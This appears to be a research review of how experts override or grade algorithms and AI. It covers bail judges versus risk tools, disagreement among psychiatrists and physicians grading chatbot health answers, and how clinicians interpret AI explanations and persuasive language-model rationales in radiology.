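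Angelova and colleagues call a judge "low-skill" if there is at least a 90% probability that the judge does worse than the algorithm. They call all other judges "high-skill", even one with an 85% probability of doing worse. The misconduct rate under the high-skill judges as a group was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the rate under the low-skill judges was 3.5 points above it.

A court could not have identified the skilled judges from their CVs. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict skill, and neither did how often a judge overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only significant result in eight tests, and it was barely significant.

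A separate study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments, described in Inquest, found that judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention, and that they set bail about 32% higher. This suggests they are stricter, but they aren't necessarily less skilled.

Both groups of judges used the facts behind the risk score in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those facts alone. If the court had followed these predictions, the two groups would have had nearly identical misconduct rates. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups seems to come from how they use other information.

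The researchers could see much of that information. Judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's notes on aggravating factors. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of their risk. Low-skill judges were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors, even though those factors predicted misconduct.

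Low-skill judges also reacted more to unrelated cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. A defendant's chance of release could therefore depend on who had appeared in court a few days earlier, which is a form of occasion noise.

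In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group reported giving less weight to race and other demographic facts, and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to focus on the factors that matter, or adding those factors to the algorithm. Training may have a limited effect, because predictable habits in using the facts in the report account for only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which the low-skill judges fell short. The rest may be inconsistency, which is harder to correct with a list of factors.

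Some of the high-skill judges' success may also come from the conditions they set for release, not from better prediction. They were 13 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order pretrial supervision and 9 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will have a lower misconduct rate even without being better at choosing whom to release. The comparison with the algorithm can't separate the effect of these conditions from the effect of better prediction.

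### Testing the assumptions

The results depend on extrapolating the line to defendants whom nobody released. Angelova and colleagues also tried a more cautious method, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then considers the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. Even then, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The comparison with chance is less robust because it depends on the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants, which falls from 14.7% to 13.5% when the line is allowed to curve.

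*A single objective.* The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct when deciding on release. This makes bail more suitable for the test than sentencing in Virginia, where a judge may also want to punish or deter. The method allows for a judge who is strict or lenient with everyone, but not for one whose threshold varies between defendants. If a judge accepts more risk from a mother of young children and releases her ahead of people with lower risk scores, the method would count this as a prediction error, even if the judge predicted her risk correctly.

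Angelova and colleagues looked for signs of such differences. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they split defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. They also considered whether low-skill judges gave up accuracy to reduce racial disparities, but the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller disparities. These checks would catch a judge who favours a whole group but could miss one who responds to individual circumstances.

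Judges don't always act on risk alone, even when the law requires it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that, just before the vote, judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The election probably changed the judges' incentives, much as the recommendations did in Albright's Kentucky study.

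A different tool or a different set of judges could reverse a result found in one city. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk tools in criminal courts, including the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made about as many errors as judges who didn't see them. Always following the recommendations would have produced more errors than judges made without them, and would have imposed cash bail too often, so judges in that court had good reason to override the tool.

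Other studies in the review are closer to Angelova and colleagues' findings. Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next riskiest defendants. Using the same data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This doesn't contradict the 90%, because the 20% is a minimum and the two figures measure different things.

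Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that substantial gaps remain in what researchers know about how judges differ in responding to AI advice. They call the evidence on what distinguishes the better judges suggestive, because it comes from a sample of only 62.

### Overrides in parole and child welfare

Parole officers in Georgia decide how closely to supervise people released from prison, and can override the level an algorithm recommends. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 cases near the cut-offs between levels, treating the assignment of officers as random. Fewer parolees were arrested again within three years when officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, but there was no significant change when officers chose lighter supervision.

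Closer supervision might have reduced arrests whoever received it, so this result alone doesn't show that the officers judged well. Their choices would show skill if the parolees they selected benefited more than others with the same score would have. The result for lighter supervision is also ambiguous. The officers may have correctly identified people who needed less supervision, or the difference between the levels may matter little.

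A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a more direct test of whether staff notice a bad output. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate, and from August 2016 they saw a risk score of 1 to 20 for most calls. The fault fed the model some incorrect data, often zeros where a family had a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model would have given with correct data.

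The workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but about 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the program marked some calls for mandatory investigation and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. Workers investigated 66% of all the calls it marked, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

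Even a correct score is only a prediction, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what the investigators did next. In the 11 to 15 range, families whose score was too low received services after more than half of the investigations, compared with 15% for the other families. This suggests that the workers were right to be concerned. But the evidence is again incomplete, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the calls that workers turned away.

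The hotline workers had an advantage over the bail judges because they could look up a family's records themselves, and those records were correct even when the model's inputs were wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. To beat a bail algorithm that is working properly, a judge has to find useful information that isn't among the algorithm's inputs. The hotline study combines all the workers' decisions, so it doesn't show whether some workers were better than others at catching the errors.

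### Judging an individual's overrides

To test its experts' overrides the way Angelova and colleagues did, an organisation needs to assign cases to experts almost at random and be able to measure the outcome. Some of its experts must also be lenient enough to release nearly everyone, so that the organisation can see what happens when they do.

Even then, it may learn more about its experts as a group than about any one of them. The average judge in the bail study heard about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, the standard error of that judge's rate is about 1.6 percentage points. The judge's rate would have to differ from the algorithm's by more than 3 points to stand out clearly, but the average loss is 2.4 points. Angelova and colleagues therefore focus on the share of judges who do better or worse than the algorithm, and warn that most of their estimates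 for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on.

This makes it hard to let only skilled judges override the algorithm, or to send them the cases where their skill matters most. Halving the standard error would take four times as many cases, which would mean nearly 14 years of data at the same caseload.

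## When experts grade the same AI-written answer

Researchers can check a judge's overrides against what released defendants later did, but they usually have only the experts' grades as a standard for a chatbot's answers.

These grades can shape what a chatbot says. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If most of the grades come from someone who marks down every answer without a disclaimer, the reward model will give higher scores to answers with disclaimers. Jafari and colleagues cite research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task, so a few experts can have a large effect.

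Grades also determine how safe or accurate a model appears in tests. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded language models' answers about health. Panels generally had five members or fewer, and researchers commonly used five-point scales and their own rubrics.

### Three psychiatrists and three ideas of a good answer

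Jafari and colleagues' study used a panel of three psychiatrists, which is a typical size. The prompts described problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, at different levels of severity and directness. For example, one person with a drinking problem says the hangovers are "killing" them, while another mentions only that their after-work routine has become more elaborate. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote the 360 answers. The psychiatrists graded each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They used eight scales, two for potential harm and six for qualities such as correctness and empathy.

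The ICC ranged from 0.09 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.30 for active listening. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 indicate poor agreement. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, so two grades for the same answer differed more, on average, than two grades picked at random from the whole set. This can happen when psychiatrists use different parts of the scale, because two grades for the same answer always come from different psychiatrists, while two random grades sometimes come from the same one.

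The researchers also measured the average distance of an answer's three grades from their mean. This is 0.44 for grades of 3, 4 and 4, and 0.67 for grades of 3, 4 and 5. The average distance was 0.60 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm, although answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations had a slightly larger average distance than either. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest.

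In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A, who gave the highest grades on average, asked "could this hurt someone?" about each answer and generally passed those that couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and failed a safe answer if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed that an answer could suit one culture and be wrong for another, and that a chatbot knows very little about the user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that further discussion could produce agreement only if someone gave up their philosophy.

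The best evidence for this is the boundaries scale, where each psychiatrist's stated rule fits their grades. C gave 92% of the answers a 2, and explained that a high grade required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

But the rubric allowed both rules. It described a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role with a recommendation of professional care when warranted. An answer that recommends a therapist, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. If the researchers had asked separately whether the answer contained a disclaimer and whether it recommended professional help, A and C might have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about how much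 a missing disclaimer matters, but a developer could decide that once instead of leaving it to each grader on all 360 answers.

C was strict about disclaimers and empathy, but C's grades on the two harm scales fit the account of C's philosophy less well. C gave the highest grades of the three experts on both, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. The rubric defines a 5 for severity as "No foreseeable harm", so C apparently found the answers the safest, unless C misread the scale. Jafari and colleagues interpret the grades the opposite way, as a sign that C saw the most danger in the answers.

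### Clinicians who agreed far more

*VERA-MH* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found much higher agreement on a subject that had divided the psychiatrists. The team generated 90 conversations between a chatbot and a second language model, which played users whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. Three clinicians from a group of six independently rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. Alpha was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

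In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found both high and low agreement between the same two raters, who came from a university counselling programme. The raters graded 60 of GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice, noting which of nine behaviours each reply contained and how strong each was. The researchers combined these ratings into three scores: "Soothe" for comforting the user, "Reframe" for offering another way to see the situation, and "Endorse" for agreeing with the user about what happened and who is to blame.

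| Study | What the experts graded | Graders per item | Form of the grade | Agreement on individual scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Single answers about mental health | 3 | 1 to 5 | Alpha from −0.20 to 0.21 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Conversations with simulated users | 3 | Mostly yes-or-no items, converted into a rating | Alpha from 0.45 to 0.74 |
| Chi and colleagues | Single replies to Reddit posts | 2 | Present or absent, then 1 to 4 for strength | Weighted kappa from 0.40 to 0.80 |

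The table gives agreement on individual scales because the 0.77 combines all five aspects of safety. Chatbots did much better on some aspects than on others, so clinicians who noticed only that pattern would agree more than they would by chance. Agreement on single aspects is lower, but still well above agreement among the psychiatrists.

### What could explain the gap

Bentley and colleagues' clinicians rated 31% of what they saw as best practice, 34% as suboptimal and 24% as having high potential for harm. The psychiatrists' grades clustered nearer the top of the scale, especially for harm. Agreement coefficients fall when the items are alike, so part of the gap in agreement between the two groups may reflect how similar the answers were. The clinicians also read conversations of up to 20 turns, so they had more information about the user than a single prompt provides. Psychiatrist B said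 they had to picture the person receiving each answer, and added, "But I might imagine a different person than you do."

The psychiatrists trained by practising together for 90 minutes. In the VERA-MH study, six counsellors and therapists practised on 40 conversations over three rounds, with feedback from an expert. The researchers kept the four whose ratings best matched an expert's and added two psychologists. The raters also shared an employer and received feedback on their agreement during the study. Jafari and colleagues object that long calibration can end up measuring conformity. The agreement score of 0.77 shows that clinicians can learn to apply this rubric consistently, but clinicians who weren't selected this way might not agree with how it defines safety.

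The clinicians filled in a rubric with 30 items, most of them yes-or-no questions, and software turned their answers into ratings. Their alpha for keeping to the limits of an AI was 0.74, compared with −0.20 for the psychiatrists on boundaries. Under Bentley and colleagues' rubric, a chatbot that fails to disclose or remind the user that it is an AI is suboptimal but has low potential for harm. This settled in advance the question that divided A and C, so the clinicians only had to check whether the reminder was there.

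A checklist also has a weakness, because a single "yes" to a harm item gives the worst rating. If one clinician thinks the chatbot should have given a crisis number and another thinks none was needed, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm (27.5% of disagreements).

*The quality that experts judge.* Chi and colleagues' results isolate this cause best, because the people, the replies and the form were the same throughout. Agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and only 0.40 for Endorse. A reply such as "that sounds really unfair" comforts the user, but it is harder to say whether it also takes the user's side. The researchers chose replies with both high and low levels of endorsement, so a lack of variety probably doesn't explain the low figure.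 But with only 60 replies, the estimate for Endorse is very uncertain, and its interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

Clinicians may find it easier to agree on how much danger a person is in than on what a chatbot should say next. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters placed 20 social media posts on a four-level scale of suicide risk, with weighted kappas between 0.94 and 0.96. However, the sample was small, and all the disagreements were by one level, which the weighting penalizes only lightly.

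The studies of psychiatrists and clinicians differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributes. A direct test would be to give the same answers to two randomly chosen groups of psychiatrists and have one group grade them on the five-point scales and the other with a checklist.

### What three graders can and cannot show

Each grader's habits influence the result more in a small panel than in a large one, though a small panel doesn't necessarily disagree more. Three graders form three pairs, and each grader belongs to two of them, so one psychiatrist with an unusual rule about disclaimers can produce most of the measured disagreement on a scale.

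Jafari and colleagues report a narrow confidence interval for the ICC across all eight scales, from 0.245 to 0.293. The interval is narrow because the study used 360 answers, and it doesn't show how much the result might have differed with three other psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues reasonably call the study an existence proof, since it shows that qualified people can disagree this much after training, but not how often they do.

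The study also can't separate the effect of a grader's philosophy from the effects of their other traits. C might have graded strictly on some scales because of an interest in culture, a low opinion of chatbots or habit. The researchers looked in the interviews for explanations of disagreements they had already measured, and people can give a coherent reason for a habit after the fact. A stronger test would have many psychiatrists state their approach before grading, then check whether those who share an approach agree more with each other. Jafari and colleagues recommend collecting such statements in advance.

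A standard formula estimates how many graders a reliable average would need. For an average of k people's grades:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The ICC across all scales was 0.27, so averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings gives a reliability of 0.53. Reaching 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists. For boundaries, where the ICC was 0.087, it would take 42, assuming the additional psychiatrists varied as much as these three. Averaging 42 psychiatrists' ratings would measure their collective opinion reliably, but it wouldn't establish whether a chatbot needs a disclaimer.

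### Disagreement across 186 physicians

HealthBench has many more graders, although 94% of its cases (one response judged on one criterion) have only two each. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the physicians' marks into three parts:

mark = overall mean + physician + criterion + residual

Differences in physicians' general leniency account for 2.4% of the variance. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% is residual variance, which neither factor explains.

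A physician can be lenient overall and still be strict about one criterion, so the low figure for leniency is compatible with the large gaps between the psychiatrists. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how strictly each physician applied each criterion, it accounted for about half of the variance they had first attributed to the criterion itself. That would be roughly 8% of the total variance, about three times the share for general leniency. C's rule about disclaimers is also a difference in how strictly a physician applies one criterion.

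The criterion has much less influence on whether physicians disagree than on whether they mark it as met. It explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method, so rewriting the worst criteria would leave most disagreements in place.

Missing information was a better predictor. For 8,526 of the cases, separate groups of physicians had already labelled the kind of uncertainty in the prompt.

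| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which graders split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or wording was unclear, while uncertainty in the medical evidence made no detectable difference. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's age. One physician may picture a toddler and mark a general answer as unsafe, while another pictures a teenager and accepts it. When the evidence is uncertain, both physicians can agree that a good answer should say so.

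Adding the missing details to test prompts is therefore worthwhile, but the benefit may be smaller than the odds ratio suggests. The kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also uses different prompts, which may have different criteria. An experiment that gave physicians the same prompt with and without the missing details would show how many splits those details prevent.

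### How much of the residual is noise

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the noise because their model has no term for the case, so differences in whether responses meet a criterion end up in the residual even when every physician agrees about them.

The split rate gives a rough estimate of the true amount of noise. (This calculation uses their published figures but is not one of their results.) If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the squared difference between two physicians' marks is 1 when they split and 0 when they agree. As with repeat readings, the average squared difference is twice the variance within a case:

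variance within a case ≈ 0.225 / 2 ≈ 0.11

Disagreement about the same case accounts for 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or about three-fifths. The other 0.07 comes from differences between cases. The residual is 0.148, about four-fifths of the total. Disagreement can account for no more than 0.11 of that, so at least a quarter of the residual reflects differences between responses that the physicians agreed on.

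These figures also imply an alpha of about 0.4, between the results for the psychiatrists and those for the VERA-MH clinicians. That means the physicians disagreed about three-fifths as much as they would have by chance, which is still a lot. None of them marked the same cases twice, so nobody knows how much of this disagreement would persist if they did. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at borderline abnormal breast biopsies a second time and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the HealthBench physicians were that inconsistent, many of their disagreements would be momentary errors rather than differences of opinion.

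### Averaging the grades or keeping them apart

The best argument for averaging experts' grades is that experts make momentary mistakes. If two physicians disagree because one misread a sentence, keeping both grades means keeping an error, and an average over several physicians will be closer to what they would say on reflection. A developer also needs a definite target, since a chatbot's answer either includes a disclaimer or doesn't.

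Experts' average score can be a useful standard even when the individual experts disagree. Chi and colleagues compared two language models' scores for Endorse with the average of their two experts' scores and found weighted kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, compared with only 0.40 between the experts themselves. The researchers warn that this doesn't make the models better judges than the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks and makes the standard easier to match.

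With few graders, the spread of grades is unreliable. If 60% of all physicians would mark a criterion as met, two physicians chosen at random will both say "met" 36% of the time and both say "not met" 16% of the time, so more than half of such cases would look unanimous. Two marks can't show the true 60%, so a developer who wants to train a model on the range of expert opinion needs many more than two graders per case.

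The case for keeping grades separate is strongest when experts apply different rules. On the boundaries scale, averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still "mildly over-directive". Neither psychiatrist thought that, and it may not be true of the answer. Jafari and colleagues add that averaging is a policy choice with consequences for users. Strict boundaries may stop people relying too much on a chatbot, but could also drive away those with no other support. Averaging the grades results in a compromise between these risks without anyone having decided that it is right.

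A majority vote can hide one expert's warning that an answer could cause harm. Bentley and colleagues tested an automated judge against the majority rating of three clinicians. Their figures imply that clinicians were split between best practice and high potential for harm in about 30 of the 450 sets of ratings. Where two chose best practice, the chatbot's behaviour counts as safe, and an automated judge that agrees with the third clinician is marked wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that keeping all the individual ratings would let a benchmark distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians.

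*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a compromise for a study with two clinicians. When the clinicians disagreed, the researchers used the more experienced clinician's label, then recalculated their conclusions with the other clinician's labels. This check shows whether a conclusion depends on whose label the researchers chose, which matters because the more experienced clinician can be wrong.

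Storing every grade costs almost nothing, and a developer can average the grades later but can't recover them from an average. Deciding how to use them is harder. When graders disagree about what an answer contains or how well it does something, adding graders and averaging their grades will help. When they disagree about a rule, such as whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, someone should choose the rule, write it into the rubric and disclose whose view it reflects. For a crisis line, Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose approach suits people in immediate danger. This is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, because one user may be in crisis and another may only want advice about a stressful week.

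## How experts read the same explanation differently

Developers often attach an explanation to a prediction to help experts judge when to follow the prediction. But two experts can interpret the same explanation differently, and an explanation can persuade them to accept a wrong answer as well as a right one.

### What an explanation shows about the model

| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves open |
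|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Which parts of an image most affected the prediction | What the model responded to in that place |
| Weighted features | How far each input raised or lowered the prediction, according to one method | Whether changing that input would change the real risk |
| Similar cases | Earlier cases that the model treats as most like this one | Which similarities mattered |
| Written rationale | An argument for the answer | Whether the model reached the answer that way |

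Suppose a program gives a patient a 30% risk of heart disease, when its average for all patients is 20%. SHAP, a method that lists weighted features, might attribute +7 points of the difference to cholesterol, +5 to age and −2 to exercise. The 7 points describe how the program uses cholesterol, not what cholesterol does to the patient, but a doctor could easily conclude that lowering this patient's cholesterol would remove 7 points of risk. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) makes the same point about genetic predictions. Many explanation methods describe correlations that a model has learned, not biological mechanisms.

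*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a subtler mistake. A doctor who sees the SHAP value for one patient's age will naturally assume that similar patients of about the same age have similar SHAP values for age, but they may not. The paper proposes attaching a card to each explanation to prevent such misreadings.

Asking doctors to rate an explanation's usefulness won't show whether they misread it. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports a pilot study in which ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians rated the usefulness of four kinds of explanation on three cases. Their ratings agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71. One kind used statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". One doctor may read this as a description of the program's output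 and another as the expected effect of treatment, yet both may rate it very useful.

### Two readings of one heatmap

In an invented example, a program gives an 80% probability that a patient has a collapsed lung, and its heatmap is brightest over the upper left chest. Two radiologists see a faint dark rim there, which could be escaped air. They also see a tube that a surgeon inserted to drain air from an earlier collapse.

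One radiologist thinks the program used the right part of the image, and becomes more confident that the lung has collapsed. The other thinks the program used that part for the wrong reason, and ignores the prediction. If many of the collapsed lungs in the training data had tubes beside them, the program may have learned to recognise the tube, which can still be there after the lung has recovered.

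The heatmap fits both theories because the area it highlights contains both the air and the tube. The developer could test them by digitally erasing the tube and running the program again. If the probability fell from 80% to 30%, the second radiologist's suspicion would be well founded.

Clinicians often judge an explanation by whether it matches what they already believe. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) found that explanations of individual predictions helped clinicians trust a model, particularly when the main features fitted their clinical knowledge. This is a sensible check, but two clinicians with different beliefs about a disease will judge the same explanation differently. An explanation that matches a mistaken belief also tends to strengthen that belief.

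An explanation can direct experts to evidence they can examine for themselves. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of a system that estimates infants' risk of cerebral palsy from video. The developers expected clinicians to want technical explanations of how the system worked, but the clinicians wanted to compare its findings with their own. After clinicians disagreed about one infant and gathered around the video to discuss it, the developers thought of marking the parts of a video that indicated the most risk. Clinicians could then watch those parts again and decide whether they agreed. This is a case study, so it doesn't show how often a second look would settle a disagreement.

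Experts can also agree that an explanation is bad. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heatmaps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. A score for how well the heatmaps matched each radiologist's expectations ranged from 0.05 to 0.41. Despite this range, five said they fully distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it. They complained of highlights that were too broad or in the wrong place.

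### Readers with different training

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed giving the same explanation to groups with different backgrounds, such as engineers and passengers of self-driving cars, and comparing their reactions. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison between people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded space explorers. The robots all took the same steps, but one gave reasons for each step in ordinary language, another only described the step, and the third displayed the numbers that determined it.

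The numbers were the robot's estimates of how useful each possible action would be. They determined its choice but didn't explain why one action was more useful than another. People with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers too much, for different reasons, and those with an AI background were more prone to it. Technical training therefore doesn't necessarily protect someone from overrating an explanation. The study measured impressions, such as how intelligent a robot seemed, so it doesn't show how professionals would act on an explanation in their own field.

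Ehsan and colleagues also cite fieldwork in which business analysts used an accuracy score to judge whether the system was good or bad, while data scientists used the same score to think about false positives and false negatives.

*The Explainability Paradox* (Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, 2022) studied how people interact with explanations in digital pathology, where a model analyses images of tissue. Pathologists clearly preferred visual explanations. But a picture can be easy to read and still leave the model's reason unclear, as the collapsed lung example shows.

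AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a 2023 experiment led by Susanne Gaube, in which doctors saw marks on chest X-rays showing the area the AI's advice was based on. Internal and emergency medicine physicians read the X-rays significantly better with the marks. Radiologists became more confident, but their slight improvement was not significant. These results don't prove that the marks helped one group more than the other, because a significant gain and a non-significant one can be close in size.

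A larger comparison found that training affected when an explanation helped. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong on two. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians were accurate 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. Boxes helped non-radiologists only when the AI reported high confidence, and radiologists only when it reported low confidence. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was about 25% with either explanation. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right.

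Radiologists had drawn the boxes and chosen the examples, so these explanations were probably clearer than those from a real model.

### An explanation that changed trust but not decisions

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* measured differences between individual readers. Twenty Dutch radiologists and residents each assessed seven CT scans, first alone and then with AI findings. Half of them also saw an explanation for each lung nodule, which listed its diameter, density, edges and location. Everyone first took a tutorial on what the AI could and couldn't do, and half received a version with questions and feedback.

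Neither the type of tutorial nor the explanation significantly affected how often the radiologists revised their assessments. With only ten people in each group compared, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also estimated how much of the variation in whether someone revised an assessment came from differences between radiologists.

| Revision after seeing the AI | Assessments revised, out of 140 | Variance due to differences between radiologists |
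|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 | About 3% |
| Probability of cancer | 32 | About 20% |
| Follow-up advice | 12 | About 7% |

By the usual formula for yes-or-no outcomes, a 20% share means that a radiologist one standard deviation below average would revise the probability of cancer in roughly 10% of cases, and one the same distance above average in roughly 40%. These percentages are calculated from the published figures and are not a result in the paper. The 20% estimate is rough because it comes from 20 people. It also describes a general readiness to revise, so it doesn't show whether two radiologists interpreted the same explanation differently. None of the radiologists' measured characteristics, such as age or experience, predicted their trust or understanding.

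Trust in the AI fell significantly among radiologists who saw the explanations, but not among those who didn't. Some who saw them had noticed that nodules with similar listed features received different probabilities of cancer. Their doubts were understandable, but the participants didn't know that two expert radiologists, not the model, had written the features to simulate an explanation. The model could have based its probabilities on something the list left out.

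### Good arguments for wrong answers

Language models can explain their answers fluently, which may help a reader check an answer but can also make a wrong one more convincing. A study published in *Radiology* on August 11, 2026 measured both effects, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. AuntMinnie says Jiyoung Song at Seoul National University Hospital led the team, while RT Medical names Taehee Lee.

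Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases, first alone and then with a language model's suggestion and rationale. According to RT Medical, the model was randomly chosen from two. GPT-5, given image descriptions written by radiologists, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right in 27%.

Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if readers rejected 20% of correct suggestions and accepted 40% of incorrect ones, better rationales would change those rates to 16% and 53%. Readers with greater expertise were less likely to accept an incorrect suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), which would lower the 53% to 38%.

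One patient had a solitary fibrous tumour in the chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a different kind of tumour, and gave a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Another patient had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of five readers missed it at first, but all five diagnosed it correctly after seeing the model's correct suggestion and a rationale that scored 5.

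The researchers randomised the model but not the quality of the rationale. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to argue for, and readers might have accepted it even without a rationale. To isolate the effect of the writing, a study would need to randomly assign strong and weak rationales to the same wrong diagnosis.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), randomised the format of the explanation. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. A control group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points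 more accurate than those who saw the brief answer.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes, but their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model cast doubt on this.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
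| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw only a brief answer. They also agreed with correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation contained errors. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, those errors should have made them more hesitant.

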